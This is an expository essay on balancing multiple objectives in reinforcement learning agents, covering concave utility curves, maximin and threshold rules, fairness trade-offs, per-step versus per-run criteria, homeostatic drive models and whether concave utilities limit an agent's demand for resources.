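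The position of zero raises a similar difficulty. Developers often train reward models for language models on people's choices between two answers, and these choices reveal only the difference between the answers' rewards. Adding 100 to every reward would fit the choices equally well. This shift doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks answers, but it can change how a product ranks them, since 2 is twice 1 while 102 is barely more than 101. Xiong and Singh therefore assume that some known reference policy has the same average reward on every objective. The theory needs an assumption of this sort, but developers can't test it using people's choices between answers.

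Gao and colleagues instead tied the scale to the task. They scored each molecular property that needed improving on an S-shaped curve that gives 0.5 at the target value, with its steepness set by the size of the required improvement. For properties that were already good, the score stays high within a tolerance band and drops outside it. Adding these curves raised the success rate from 39.7 to 48.9 percent. Changing units alone can't alter how a geometric mean ranks molecules, so the improvement probably came from the new shape of the scores, which level off once a property has clearly passed its target.

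## Strong balancing and the objective that cannot catch up

High curvature lets an agent find compromises inside a dented front and keeps it from neglecting an objective because the yield is low, so a designer might choose the highest curvature available. As ρ grows without bound, the rule approaches *maximin*, which picks the option whose lowest amount is highest. Maximin prefers amounts of 5, 5 and 5 to amounts of 4, 90 and 90. It is also indifferent between 5, 5, 5 and 5, 90, 90, which seems perverse. *Leximin* fixes this by comparing the second-lowest amounts when the lowest are equal, then the third-lowest if those are equal too, and so on. For any two options with positive amounts, the constant-curvature sum agrees with leximin once ρ is high enough.

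*Lexicographic ordering* sounds similar, but the designer ranks the objectives in advance, and a lower-ranked objective counts only when the options tie on every higher-ranked one. Exact ties are rare, so the second objective would hardly ever matter. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) studies a version that creates ties on purpose. The designer sets a threshold for every objective except the last, and the rule treats all amounts above a threshold as equal. In effect, an objective's curve is infinitely steep below its threshold, compared with the curves of everything ranked lower, and flat above it.

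### When the agent meets a threshold, and when it can't

Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort, each of which produces one unit of A, B or C. A and B each have a threshold of 20, and C comes last. The agent produces 20 of A, 20 of B and 60 of C. With 100 million units of effort, it would put all but 40 into C, because the last objective has no threshold and is as open-ended as it would be in a weighted sum.

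If A's threshold is 200 instead, the agent can't reach it but still puts all 100 units into A. B and C get nothing, since the agent prioritizes any shortfall in A over them. Tercan and Prabhu describe an earlier algorithm by Uchibe and Doya that does the opposite, ignoring the most badly violated constraints when it can't find a step compatible with all of them. Tercan and Prabhu object that an ignored constraint may be one of the most important.

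An agent may also stop acting. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, tested lexicographic rules on agents that had to do a task while limiting their side effects. In one task, which Farama Foundation's *breakable bottles* reproduces, the agent moves left or right between five positions and can carry up to two bottles. According to Smith and colleagues, the thresholded agents in the 2021 paper sometimes stopped taking useful actions when the risk of breaking the safety limit was too high. They suggest that an agent holding two bottles could neither let one go nor move on to finish the task.

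Maximin can cause the same paralysis without any threshold. Suppose an agent has twenty objectives, all at zero, and every available action raises nineteen of them by 10 and lowers one by 1. Under maximin, the agent would do nothing. Under SFELLA, the curve that is logarithmic for gains and exponential for losses, it would act, because the gains add about 45.6 to the score and the loss subtracts only 1.7.

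Thresholds also make an agent sensitive to small errors in its estimates. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, simulated this with a version of the submarine task where the rule was to find the most treasure within 13 time steps. One route reaches treasure worth 18.5 but takes 14 steps, so the rule ranks it eighth out of ten. When they added 2.5 to every estimate, the route seemed to meet the time limit and jumped to first place. This kind of error doesn't change the ranking under a weighted sum, because it raises every option's score equally. Under the threshold rule, even slight overestimates caused many wrong choices, and large ones made almost every choice wrong.

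### One objective with a hundredth of the yield

The main difficulty with strong balancing appears when one objective is much harder than the others. Suppose A and B each have a yield of 1, C has a yield of 0.01, and there are 100 units of effort to divide among them. The effort formula from the previous section gives these results.

| Curvature ρ | C's share of the effort | Amount of A and of B | Amount of C |
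|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 49.8 each | 0.005 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 33.3% | 33.3 each | 0.33 |
| 2 | 83.3% | 8.3 each | 0.83 |
| very large (maximin) | 98.0% | 0.98 each | 0.98 |

When the agent moves from the logarithm to maximin, it loses nearly 65 units of A and B combined and gains about 0.65 of a unit of C. Maximin puts almost all of the agent's effort into the lagging objective, where effort achieves the least. The agent is therefore about as fixated on one objective as it was under a weighted sum, which puts all of its effort where it achieves the most.

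If C's yield falls further, to 0.0001, maximin assigns it 99.98 percent of the effort. If the yield is exactly zero, C stays at zero whatever the agent does. Maximin then ranks all splits equally, while under leximin the best plan divides all the effort equally between A and B. So the best plan under leximin changes completely depending on whether C is impossible or only nearly impossible, and a real agent could rarely be sure which.

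The functions that can handle losses differ considerably in how much they allocate to C. When all three objectives start at zero, Rolf's MORE allocates about 89 of the 100 units to C, while SFELLA allocates none. But if C starts at −3, SFELLA allocates about 80 units to it, which only raises it to about −2.2. An agent that neglects a hard objective may therefore devote most of its resources to it once it falls into deficit.

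Spending nearly everything on the lagging objective is right if the objectives are complements, like left and right shoes. It is a mistake if the steep curve overstates the value of a little more C relative to what the agent gives up.

Political philosophers have had a similar argument. John Rawls proposed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that social and economic inequalities should benefit the worst-off members of society. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected in 1973 that maximin seems to require medical treatments that keep people barely alive, at such expense that everyone else would be reduced to poverty. This is often called the bottomless pit objection. Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of society and assumed that everyone's needs fall within a normal range, which excludes the hardest cases without resolving them. His principle can also be defended as fair to the people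 who are worst off, a defence that doesn't apply to many machine objectives, such as keeping a water tank full. If each objective stands for a different person's interests, however, both the defence and the objection apply.

A badly chosen target can make one objective absorb all of an agent's resources, even when the yields are equal. Pihlakas warns that an agent chasing an unachievable target on one objective may do serious damage to others whose targets are correct, so listing the right objectives isn't enough. Suppose an agent has 100 units to spend on A, B and C, each with a yield of 1 and a target of 20, and the penalty for each is the square of its shortfall. The agent spends 60 units to meet every target and leaves 40 unused. If the designer mistakenly enters 2,000 as the target for C, the agent spends all 100 units on C and none on A or B, because with such a large shortfall, each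 unit spent on C reduces the total penalty far more than a unit spent on A or B.

Measuring each shortfall as a percentage of its target would protect A and B in this example. They would reach about 19.8 each, and the remaining 60 or so units would go to C. Even then, the agent would never reach its stopping point.

Pihlakas also points out that other people could exploit such an agent by pushing one of its measurements far out of range. The more strongly the agent balances, the more control this would give them over its effort.

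### Softer curves, caps and revised targets

Moderate curvature may be a reasonable compromise. At ρ = 0.8, for example, C gets about 14 percent of the effort. But the curve doesn't reflect whether a hard objective is vital or merely nice to have. That share may be far too little if C is the air supply, or a waste if C is a slightly tidier warehouse. A designer can add weights to reflect this (at ρ = 2, giving C a weight of 0.01 brings its share back to a third), but choosing them well requires some idea of the yields in advance.

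Tercan and Prabhu also discuss setting targets relative to what the agent can achieve. The user might ask for a journey at most 20 percent slower than the fastest possible one, instead of asking to arrive within 30 minutes. Such a target can always be met, but meeting it can still take a lot of effort. If C comes first in the ranking, the agent can achieve at most 1 unit of C with 100 units of effort, so a 20 percent allowance requires 0.8 of a unit, which takes 80 units of effort.

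A cap on effort limits the damage more directly. If no objective may take more than 40 of the 100 units, maximin gives C 40 and leaves 30 each for A and B. The cap has to be an absolute amount, because a 40 percent cap would rise if the agent enlarged its budget. But the cap would also stop the agent from concentrating on a real emergency, such as a fire that takes 60 units to put out.

People could instead revise the target when it turns out to be unrealistic. Smith and colleagues propose that an agent should ask for help when its curved score rules out an action that a weighted sum would have chosen and it has no other usable plan. The agent stuck with two bottles would then ask for help, but an agent putting 98 percent of its effort into C would not, because it does have a plan. A better trigger for this case would be a large and continuing effort that achieves very little. Pihlakas expects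 corrections to be easier when an agent has many balanced objectives, because less depends on any one change. That seems plausible when all the objectives are near their targets, but doubtful when the one being corrected is so far behind that it determines almost everything the agent does.

The replies work best together. A moderate curve prevents most fixations, and a cap limits the losses from the rest and gives people time to correct the target. All of them require someone to judge how much C is worth, which strong balancing seemed to make unnecessary.

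### The price of fairness

Even without an extreme laggard, balancing usually reduces the total. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, studied how to divide resources among several parties, or players. They define the *price of fairness* as the share of total utility lost by choosing a fair division instead of the one with the highest sum. They considered proportional fairness, which corresponds to the logarithm, and max-min fairness, which corresponds to maximin. For n players who could each reach the same maximum utility, and a Pareto front with no inward dent, the loss is at most

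- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n under proportional fairness
- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under max-min fairness.

These bounds are 8.6 and 11.1 percent with two players, 17.9 and 25 percent with three, and 46.8 and 66.9 percent with ten.

A simple case reaches the max-min bound for three objectives. An agent has 60 hours, and each hour produces either one unit of A and one of B, or one unit of C. Spending every hour on A and B gives a total of 120. Under maximin, the agent splits its time equally between the two activities and produces 30 units of each good, for a total of 90, a loss of 25 percent. The logarithm gives 40, 40 and 20, a loss of 16.7 percent, slightly below its bound. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) confirms that the max-min formula can't be improved when the maximum utilities are equal, and it gives tighter bounds for proportional fairness.

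These are worst cases, so a particular agent may lose much less. But they assume equal maximum utilities, and the loss can be greater when the maximums differ. In the example with yields of 1, 1 and 0.01, a weighted sum reaches a total of 100, the logarithm 67 and maximin 2.9. But if we count C in units a hundred times smaller, the yields become equal and neither form of balancing loses anything. The price of fairness is therefore meaningful only if one unit of each objective is worth about the same.

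### Protein as a lagging objective

An agent with a fixed budget can put more effort into a lagging objective only by taking it from the others. An agent that can gather more resources may also increase its total consumption. Human appetite may be an example. Stephen Simpson and David Raubenheimer proposed in 2005 that people regulate their protein intake more strongly than their intake of fat and carbohydrate. According to this *protein leverage hypothesis*, people whose food contains less protein eat more overall to make up for it.

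If protein had full priority, a drop in its share of the diet would make people eat much more. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day, 15 percent of them from protein, gets 300 kilocalories of protein. If protein fell to 10 percent, that person would have to eat 3,000 kilocalories, 50 percent more, to get the same amount.

Gosby, Conigrave and colleagues (2011), in *Testing Protein Leverage in Lean Humans*, tested the idea with 22 lean volunteers, who ate as much as they liked during three four-day periods. The menus contained 10, 15 or 25 percent protein, and the researchers matched the foods for taste and variety to disguise the difference. *Protein appetite as an integrator in the obesity system* reports that lowering protein from 15 to 10 percent raised energy intake by 12 percent. That increase made up for only some of the missing protein. In the example above, the person would eat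 2,240 kilocalories and get 224 from protein, a quarter less than before.

That is closer to moderate balancing than to strict priority. An agent with setpoints of 2,000 kilocalories in total and 300 from protein, and equal penalties on the squared percentage deviations, would eat about 15 percent more. The similar figure may be a coincidence and isn't evidence of how appetite works, but the example shows that a compromise between two setpoints can raise total consumption.

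Later studies also found partial compensation. In *Developmental contributions to macronutrient selection*, a trial with adults who had survived malnutrition, energy intake rose steadily as protein fell from 25 to 10 percent. The participants may not have been in a stable metabolic state at the start, so it is hard to tell whether they were eating towards a particular protein target. *Dietary Macronutrient Composition and Protein Concentration for Weight Loss Maintenance* followed 1,518 adults who had lost weight, and found that those whose diets had a lower share of protein ate more and regained more weight over 12 months.

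*Evidence for protein leverage in a general population sample of children* measured the strength of the effect on a scale where −1 means full priority for protein and 0 means none. It found −0.36 at about age 8, −0.26 at about 10 and −0.25 at about 16. On the same scale, the 12 percent rise among Gosby's volunteers corresponds to about −0.28. Food records alone are weaker evidence than the trials, because an extra bag of crisps automatically raises total energy and lowers protein's share of it. The children who ate more didn't have a higher body mass index for their age, so the study supports protein leverage more than the further claim that leverage causes obesity.

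## Where the curve is applied: the total, each step or the whole run

A curve with the right steepness can still fail to balance the objectives if it is applied to the wrong quantity. A designer can apply it to the sum of the objectives, to each objective's reward at every step, or to each objective's total over a whole run (one attempt at a task from start to finish). The formulas look similar, but they lead agents to behave quite differently.

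### A curve on the total

The agent with 100 units of effort and yields of 1.1, 1 and 1 gets a total of 110 by putting everything into A and about 103 by splitting its effort evenly. If the designer scores the logarithm of the total, these become 4.70 and 4.64, so the agent still puts everything into A. Any other curve that keeps rising gives the same result, because it never changes which of two numbers is larger. For this reason Skalse and Abate count a rising function of a weighted sum as linear. To get balance, the designer has to apply a curve to each objective before adding the results.

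A curve on the total changes how the agent ranks outcomes if the curve eventually turns down. With a setpoint of 50, for example, the agent prefers a total of 50 to a total of 110. But it is indifferent between values of 50, 0 and 0 and values of 17, 17 and 16, because both add up to 50.

A rising curve on the total does change the agent's attitude to risk. In the earlier coin toss, an agent that took square roots preferred a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. It would have preferred the guarantee even if the amount had been slightly smaller.

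Risk aversion can look like balancing. Suppose A and B each succeed or fail with even odds, independently of each other. A returns 2.2 per unit of effort if it succeeds, and B returns 2. Putting all 100 units into A gives a higher average total than an even split, 110 against 105. But an agent that maximizes the average square root of the total prefers the even split, which scores 8.7 against 7.4 for all-A. If it learns beforehand that A will succeed, it puts everything into A, because it values only the total and not having some of both.

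### Each step or the whole run

Suppose an agent acts for ten steps and earns one unit of either A or B at each step. The designer applies ln(1+x) to each objective and adds the results. The scores depend on what x stands for, even though this formula seems to be what balancing requires.

| What the curve acts on | Ten steps on A | Five steps on each | Coin flip between ten on A and ten on B |
|---|---|---|---|
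| Reward at each step | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| Totals of each run | 2.40 | 3.58 | 2.40 |
| Average totals over many runs | 2.40 | 3.58 | 3.58 |

If the curve is applied at each step, a step scores ln 2 whichever objective the agent chooses, so every ten-step schedule scores 10 ln 2, or 6.93. The tenth unit of A counts as much as the first because the curve restarts from zero at each step. If A yields 1.1 per step instead of 1, the agent chooses A every time and ends with 11 of A and no B, the same corner solution as under a weighted sum. If the curve were applied to the run's totals, the agent would still give five steps to each objective.

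A curve on each step is the right choice when the harm or benefit is immediate. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, but many gentle bumps don't add up to one violent crash. Hunger is different because it depends on how much the agent has eaten so far.

### Average results or every run

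The two criteria that researchers mostly use score the coin flip differently. In the formulas for them, R is the list of an agent's totals in one run, u is the curved score and E is the average over runs.

- *Scalarized expected returns* (SER) is u(E[R]). The agent averages each objective over many runs and then applies the curve.
- *Expected scalarized returns* (ESR) is E[u(R)]. The agent applies the curve to each run and then averages the scores.

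The coin flip scores the same as five steps on each objective under SER, since both average 5 of A and 5 of B, but it scores no better than ten steps on A under ESR, since every run leaves one objective with nothing. The two criteria give the same score when the objectives are combined as a weighted sum, which is why the distinction rarely comes up in ordinary reinforcement learning.

ESR is the criterion that protects a single deployment. Mertens and colleagues mention a patient who will undergo a treatment once and gains nothing from a good average over other patients. SER suits a company that processes thousands of videos a day and cares about its average power use and delay. But many runs alone don't justify SER. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) says the returns should also accumulate across runs, for instance because the same person benefits from all of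 them. If each run serves someone different, ESR is more appropriate.

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) shows this difference in a simulated taxi trained on recorded data to serve two groups of passengers. Under ESR, the taxi served both groups in each run. Under SER, it served only the first group in some runs and only the second in others, so service was balanced only on average. At one point where the taxi had already served the first group three times, the ESR agent switched to the second group, while the SER agent continued with the first. In a maze with three objectives, SER gave higher returns on average than ESR, but its returns varied much more from run to run.

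The FairDICE agent described earlier used SER, so its almost equal returns from three goals don't show whether it reached all three in any one run.

ESR doesn't guarantee balance in every run either, because it still averages the scores across runs. Suppose the agent can reliably get five of each, or use a riskier method that yields seven of each in nine runs out of ten, but ten of A and no B in the other. The riskier method has the higher average score, 3.98 against 3.58, so the agent would choose it. A steeper curve, or a separate limit on how often B may get nothing, would rule it out.

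Some problems need more than one of these curves. Mertens and colleagues simulated three workers of different skill who share three jobs with a toxic substance for 30 days. Harm rises sharply at around 25 units a day and 400 a month. With the curve applied to each day's dose, the agent kept workers on the jobs that matched their skill. The paper describes these workers as safe, but by its dose formula, the most skilled worker would receive about 17.5 units a day on the most toxic job, which is below the daily limit but adds up to 525 a month. Under ESR, the agent rotated the workers and kept everyone's monthly total near 400, but sometimes exceeded the daily limit.

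Under SER, the agent protected two workers and sacrificed the least experienced one, as did another agent that maximized the product of all three scores. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the problem is too hard for everyone to stay safe and that the employer needs more staff or better protection. The S-shaped curve probably contributed as well. It flattens far above the limit, so further exposure adds almost no penalty for a worker who is already well over it. A penalty that kept getting steeper would make such a sacrifice much less attractive. The experiment used only three random seeds per method, and the paper presents it as an illustration.

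### Why the agent needs a memory

Most learning algorithms rely on the *Bellman equation*, which sets the value of a situation equal to the next reward plus the value of the situation that follows. The agent can ignore the rewards it has already collected, because they add the same amount to every option. It can't ignore them when the curve is applied to the run's totals. In the ten-step example, another unit of A adds 0.69 to the score if the agent has none and 0.15 if it has five. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that, in general, a non-linear utility of past plus future rewards doesn't split into separate parts for the past and the future. According to *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021), many traditional multi-objective methods can't optimize ESR for this reason.

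Changing the reward doesn't solve the problem if the new reward still depends only on the present state and action. Skalse and Abate's result about weighted sums, described earlier, rules out maximin and threshold rules except in trivial cases. They also proved that, for a single objective, no such reward can make a run's return equal to the logarithm of its return under another reward, or to any other curved function of that return that keeps runs in the same order.

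The proof assumes that each step of delay shrinks a reward by no more than half, which is nearly always true in practice. It also covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those a particular environment never allows. In an environment where different histories never lead to the same state, a designer could write a reward that imitates the curve. But this would take detailed knowledge of that environment, and the reward might produce different behaviour elsewhere.

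The usual remedy is to add the totals so far to the state. Kim, Suh and colleagues then pay the agent, at each step, the amount by which its curved score has just risen:

reward at step t = F(totals after the step) − F(totals before the step)

Here F is the curved score. In the ten-step example, successive units of A give rewards of 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and so on, and the first unit of B always gives 0.69. These rewards add up exactly to the run's score, so a standard algorithm can maximize it. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because the state now contains the history that the reward depends on. However, the algorithm has many more states to learn about, since the same place in a maze counts as a different state for every combination of totals.

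Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, show that some other alternatives to a plain sum are also manageable. For an average reward, the agent can learn both the sum and the number of the rewards still to come, each of which has its own Bellman-style equation. Their method also handles the minimum, maximum and variance of a sequence of rewards. It replaces the sum over time but doesn't by itself balance several objectives.

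Under SER, the value of one more unit of A depends on how much A the policy earns on average over all its runs, so the agent can't work it out from the current run's totals. The best policy may also need to choose actions at random. In a small example by Kim, Suh and colleagues with a logarithmic score, choosing between two actions by coin flip gives average returns whose product is 25, while no single action gives a product above 16.

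### Learning from noisy averages

*Policy-gradient* methods don't need the Bellman equation. The agent tries its current policy in a batch of runs, estimates how small changes to the policy would affect the score, and adjusts the policy to improve the score. When the curve is applied to average returns, the agent multiplies the estimated effect on each objective by that objective's marginal utility. It doesn't know its true average returns, so it has to estimate the marginal utility from the batch.

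Calculating marginal utility from a batch's estimate of the average return introduces a bias. Suppose the score is logarithmic and an objective's true average is 5, so its marginal utility is 1/5, or 0.2. If half of the batches give an estimate of 2 and the other half give 8, the estimates average to the correct value of 5. But the marginal utilities calculated from them are 0.5 and 0.125, which average 0.31. The agent therefore gives this objective over 50 percent too much weight because its returns are noisy.

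Larger batches reduce the bias but require more runs. *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2021) proved that its method gets within an error ε of the best possible score after a number of runs that grows as 1/ε⁴, so cutting the error to a tenth would take 10,000 times as many runs. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) reduced the growth to 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, so the same improvement takes about 100 times as many. This rate matches the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning.

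The algorithm imitates a large batch with fewer runs on average. It starts with an estimate of marginal utility from a single run and adds a correction. To calculate the correction, it picks a level q at random, with probability 1/2 for level 1, 1/4 for level 2 and so on, and collects 2^q runs. It subtracts the marginal utility estimated from the first half of these runs from the one estimated from all of them, then multiplies the difference by 2^q to make up for how rarely it picks the higher levels. If 2^q exceeds a preset maximum, it skips the correction. On average, the result equals the estimate from a batch of about that maximum size, while the expected number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the maximum.

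Ganesh and Aggarwal also proved that this procedure is unnecessary for smooth enough curves, because the largest part of the bias cancels and a standard policy-gradient method reaches the same rate. The constant-curvature family qualifies if every average return stays above some fixed positive level, so the guarantee gets weaker as an objective approaches zero, where balancing matters most. Both results are for SER, so they make it easier to learn a policy that is balanced on average but don't help to protect each run.

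### Reward as a fall in drive

Setpoint designs can avoid part of the memory problem, because a quantity such as stored food already records the past. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin built a theory of animal motivation on this idea. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's internal state by a list of levels h₁, h₂ and so on, such as glucose and temperature, each with a setpoint h*. The *drive* D measures how far the animal is from all its setpoints:

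D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m set the shape of the curve. The reward for an action is the fall in drive it causes, and a rise in drive counts as a punishment. If n > m > 1, a meal is worth more to a hungrier animal, and each extra bite is worth less than the one before.

Needs also compete under these settings. With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that is 2 units short of food but has enough water lowers its drive from 4 to 1 by eating one unit of food, for a reward of 3. If it is also 3 units short of water, the same food lowers its drive only from 9.85 to 9.06, for a reward of about 0.8. A unit of water would earn about 4.2, so the animal drinks first. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence of similar competition in real animals, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour. Their own results are proofs and simulations, which show that the formula can reproduce such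 patterns but not whether brains compute it.

Over a run of T steps, the rewards *telescope*, which means the intermediate terms cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

The total reward for a run is the starting drive, D, minus the final drive, because the values in between cancel. The step-by-step rewards of Kim, Suh and colleagues cancel in the same way, with F in place of −D. Suppose an animal has one need, its drive is the square of the shortfall, and it starts 3 units short. As it eats 3 units, its drive falls from 9 to 4, 1 and 0, giving rewards of 5, 3 and 1. If it then goes hungry and eats until the shortfall is gone again, the losses and gains add up to zero. Drive is never negative, so no run from this starting point can give a total reward above 9.

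The cancellation also hides what happens in between. An animal that eats at once and one that stays hungry until the last moment both earn 9. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that a drive-reducing agent must *discount* future rewards, which means multiplying them by a factor γ, below 1, for every step of delay. They prove that the policy with the highest discounted reward is then also the one with the smallest discounted deviation from the setpoints. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, which also tests agents that can reset their own needs, writes out the discounted sum for a finite run:

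D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2)D_{T−1}) − γ^(T−1)D_T

The middle term penalizes the agent for every step it spends away from its setpoints. With γ = 0.9 and three steps, an agent that removes its drive of 9 at the first step receives a reward of 9, and one that waits until the third receives 7.29. With γ = 0.99, the agent that waits receives 8.82, so the penalty for waiting is small and another reward could easily outweigh it. A designer who wants the agent to stay near its setpoints can instead penalize its drive at every step. Discounting is then unnecessary, because time spent in deficit lowers the score directly.

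The cap on total reward also disappears if the designer adds a reward term that doesn't cancel out over the steps. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by rewarding each helping with the fall in drive plus a fixed bonus. The agent gets the bonus every time it eats, so the total reward it can collect grows with the number of helpings. In their simulation, the agent ate past its setpoint and stayed above it.

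## Whether concavity limits the total demand for resources

Suppose the agent with objectives A, B and C can choose how many units of resources to gather as well as how to divide them. If gathering units doesn't lower the score and more of any objective always raises it, the agent uses every unit it can get. This holds whether the score is a weighted sum, a sum of logarithms or a sum of saturating curves. Changing the curvature changes how the agent divides the units but not how many it uses.

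With the logarithm and equal yields, an agent with R units gives R/3 to each objective, and one more unit adds 3/R to its score. The gain is 0.03 at 100 units and 0.00000003 at 100 million. It never reaches zero, so an agent that loses nothing by taking the next unit will take it. With the three setpoints of 20 from earlier, by contrast, the agent stops at 60 units, even if more are available.

### Demand when each unit has a cost

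Now suppose that each unit the agent uses subtracts c from its score. An objective with amount x and utility u(x) then contributes u(x) − cx. Another unit raises the score as long as its marginal utility is above c, so the agent stops where the two are equal.

The agent stops at the x where marginal utility equals c. For ln(1+x), marginal utility is 1/(1+x), so the agent stops at x = 1/c − 1. For the saturating curve 1 − e^(−x), marginal utility is e^(−x), so the agent stops at x = ln(1/c). For a squared penalty around a setpoint of 10, marginal utility is 2(10 − x), so the agent stops at x = 10 − c/2. The table adds two members of the constant-curvature family.

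| Utility of x | Demand at c = 0.1 | At c = 0.01 | At c = 0.001 | At c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (linear) | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 2√x (ρ = 0.5) | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | no limit |
| ln(1+x) | 9 | 99 | 999 | no limit |
| −1/x (ρ = 2) | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 | no limit |
| 1 − e^(−x) | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 | no limit |
| −(x − 10)² | 9.95 | 9.995 | 9.9995 | 10 |

With the linear objective, the agent demands nothing at any cost per unit above 1 and an unlimited amount at any cost below 1. With the concave objectives, demand grows more gradually as the cost falls, but at very different rates. Each tenfold drop in cost multiplies demand by about ten under ln(1+x) but adds only 2.3 units under 1 − e^(−x). At a cost of one billionth, demand is about a billion units under ln(1+x) and 21 under 1 − e^(−x).

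Demand for resources can be large even when the score has a ceiling. For example, if x units of resources give a score of −1/x, the score never rises above zero, but demand more than triples with every tenfold drop in unit cost because the score approaches its ceiling slowly.

### Linear, diminishing, saturating and satiable objectives

We can sort the formulas from earlier sections by the demand for resources each implies. "Diminishing" here means that marginal utility falls towards zero but the score has no upper bound.

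| Class | Demand as the cost falls towards zero | Formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | jumps from nothing to no limit | weighted sum, SEBA for performance |
| Diminishing | grows without limit, at least in proportion to 1/c | ln x, ln(1+x), other constant-curvature curves with ρ between 0 and 1, SFELLA for gains |
| Saturating | grows without limit, but more slowly and sometimes very slowly | constant curvature with ρ above 1, MORE, ELA, the S-shaped scores for drug molecules |
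| Satiable | settles at a fixed level | squared penalty around a setpoint, SEBA for alignment, Keramati and Gutkin's drive, every thresholded objective except the last |

LELA belongs with the linear formulas in practice, because its slope never falls below 1.

Keramati and Gutkin's bonus for tasty food is unusual because it adds a linear reward to a quantity that also has a setpoint. With free food, a setpoint of 10, a penalty equal to the squared distance from the setpoint, and a bonus of 4 per unit, the agent stops at 12. The bonus moves the stopping point but doesn't remove it, because each unit past the setpoint adds the same bonus but a larger penalty than the last.

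The geometric mean and the weighted p-norm divide a fixed budget just as a sum of constant-curvature curves does, but they don't limit how large a budget the agent wants. If an agent splits R units evenly among three objectives, their geometric mean is R/3, so the second hundred units raise the score by as much as the first hundred. Suppose each unit used also subtracts c from the score. If c is below 1/3, the agent always gains by using more. With a sum of three logarithms, the agent makes the same even split but stops at 3/c units, which is 30 units when c is 0.1.

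The same is true of maximin, because the smallest of three equal amounts is also R/3. An agent can therefore balance its objectives as strictly as possible and still have no more reason than a linear agent to stop gathering resources.

### The cost has to count, and it can fall

In these calculations, a cost is anything that lowers the agent's own score. If a company pays for the agent's electricity but the bill isn't included in the score, the agent chooses as if electricity were free. It also disregards damage to a river unless the designer measures that damage and includes it in the score.

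Counting an agent's effort as a loss is one way to limit its demand for resources, but it gives weak protection. Suppose an agent scores A, B and C by ln(1+x) and counts each hour of its own work as a loss of 1. At first it can gather 10 units an hour, so gathering a unit lowers its score by 0.1. It wants 9 units for each objective, or 27 in all, and works for 2.7 hours. With better tools it can gather 1,000 units an hour, and the loss per unit falls to 0.001. It now wants 999 units for each objective, or 2,997 in all, which is 111 times as much as before, and it gathers them in just under 3 hours, only 11 percent more work.

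Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point about people in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they describe asking people who claim to have no great ambitions whether they would wipe out malaria if a reliable genie offered to do it. They argue that someone can be lazy without being easily satisfied, and that a more capable person gets more done with the same effort. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* adds that many people who seem lazy grab plenty of resources in a board game. Most of these people have no easy way to win a billion dollars in real life, so their modesty may reflect what they can do rather than what they want.

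This argument rests on everyday observation, and some people do turn down easy money. But the argument fits the calculation above, in which the agent's consumption grows a hundredfold while its goals and its dislike of work stay the same.

### More objectives and more demand

Adding an objective leaves less for the others when resources are fixed, but it adds to the total demand when the agent can gather more. If each objective is scored by ln(1+x), where x is the number of units devoted to it, and each unit gathered subtracts 0.01 from the total score, the agent does best by gathering 99 units for one objective, 297 for three and 2,970 for thirty. Thirty objectives with setpoints of 10 units each require about 300 units. Having many objectives may keep any one of them from dominating and still increase the total demand for resources.

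A designer could offset this by dividing a fixed total weight among the objectives. If thirty objectives each have a weight of 1/30, the logarithmic agent's total demand is 70 units, compared with 99 for a single objective of weight 1. This works less well for the saturating curve 1 − e^(−x), where total demand still rises from 4.6 units with one objective to 36 with thirty.

A single linear objective has a much larger effect. Take the score

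ln x + ln y + 0.1z

where a unit of resources produces one unit of x, y or z. The marginal utility of x is 1/x, which falls to 0.1 at x = 10, and the same is true of y. After that, z is the better use of every further unit. An agent with 15 units gives 7.5 each to x and y and nothing to z. With 100 units it gives 10, 10 and 80, and with 1,000 it gives 10, 10 and 980. An experimenter who tested it only on budgets below 20 would never see it pursue z at all.

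The same sudden change happens when the agent has no fixed budget and the cost per unit falls. At a cost of 0.11, the agent takes about 9 units each of x and y and stops. At 0.09, its demand for z is unlimited.

This example counts against Pihlakas's expectation that homeostatic objectives make open-ended ones safer. The agent gives x and y their share of resources, but they don't affect what it does with the rest, and giving them setpoints wouldn't change that. A homeostatic objective can limit z only if pursuing z moves the homeostatic variable away from its setpoint. Suppose resources are free and each unit of z warms a room by 0.01 degrees, with a penalty equal to the square of the warming. The agent then stops at 500 units of z. If it finds a process that produces half as much heat per unit, it stops at 2,000.

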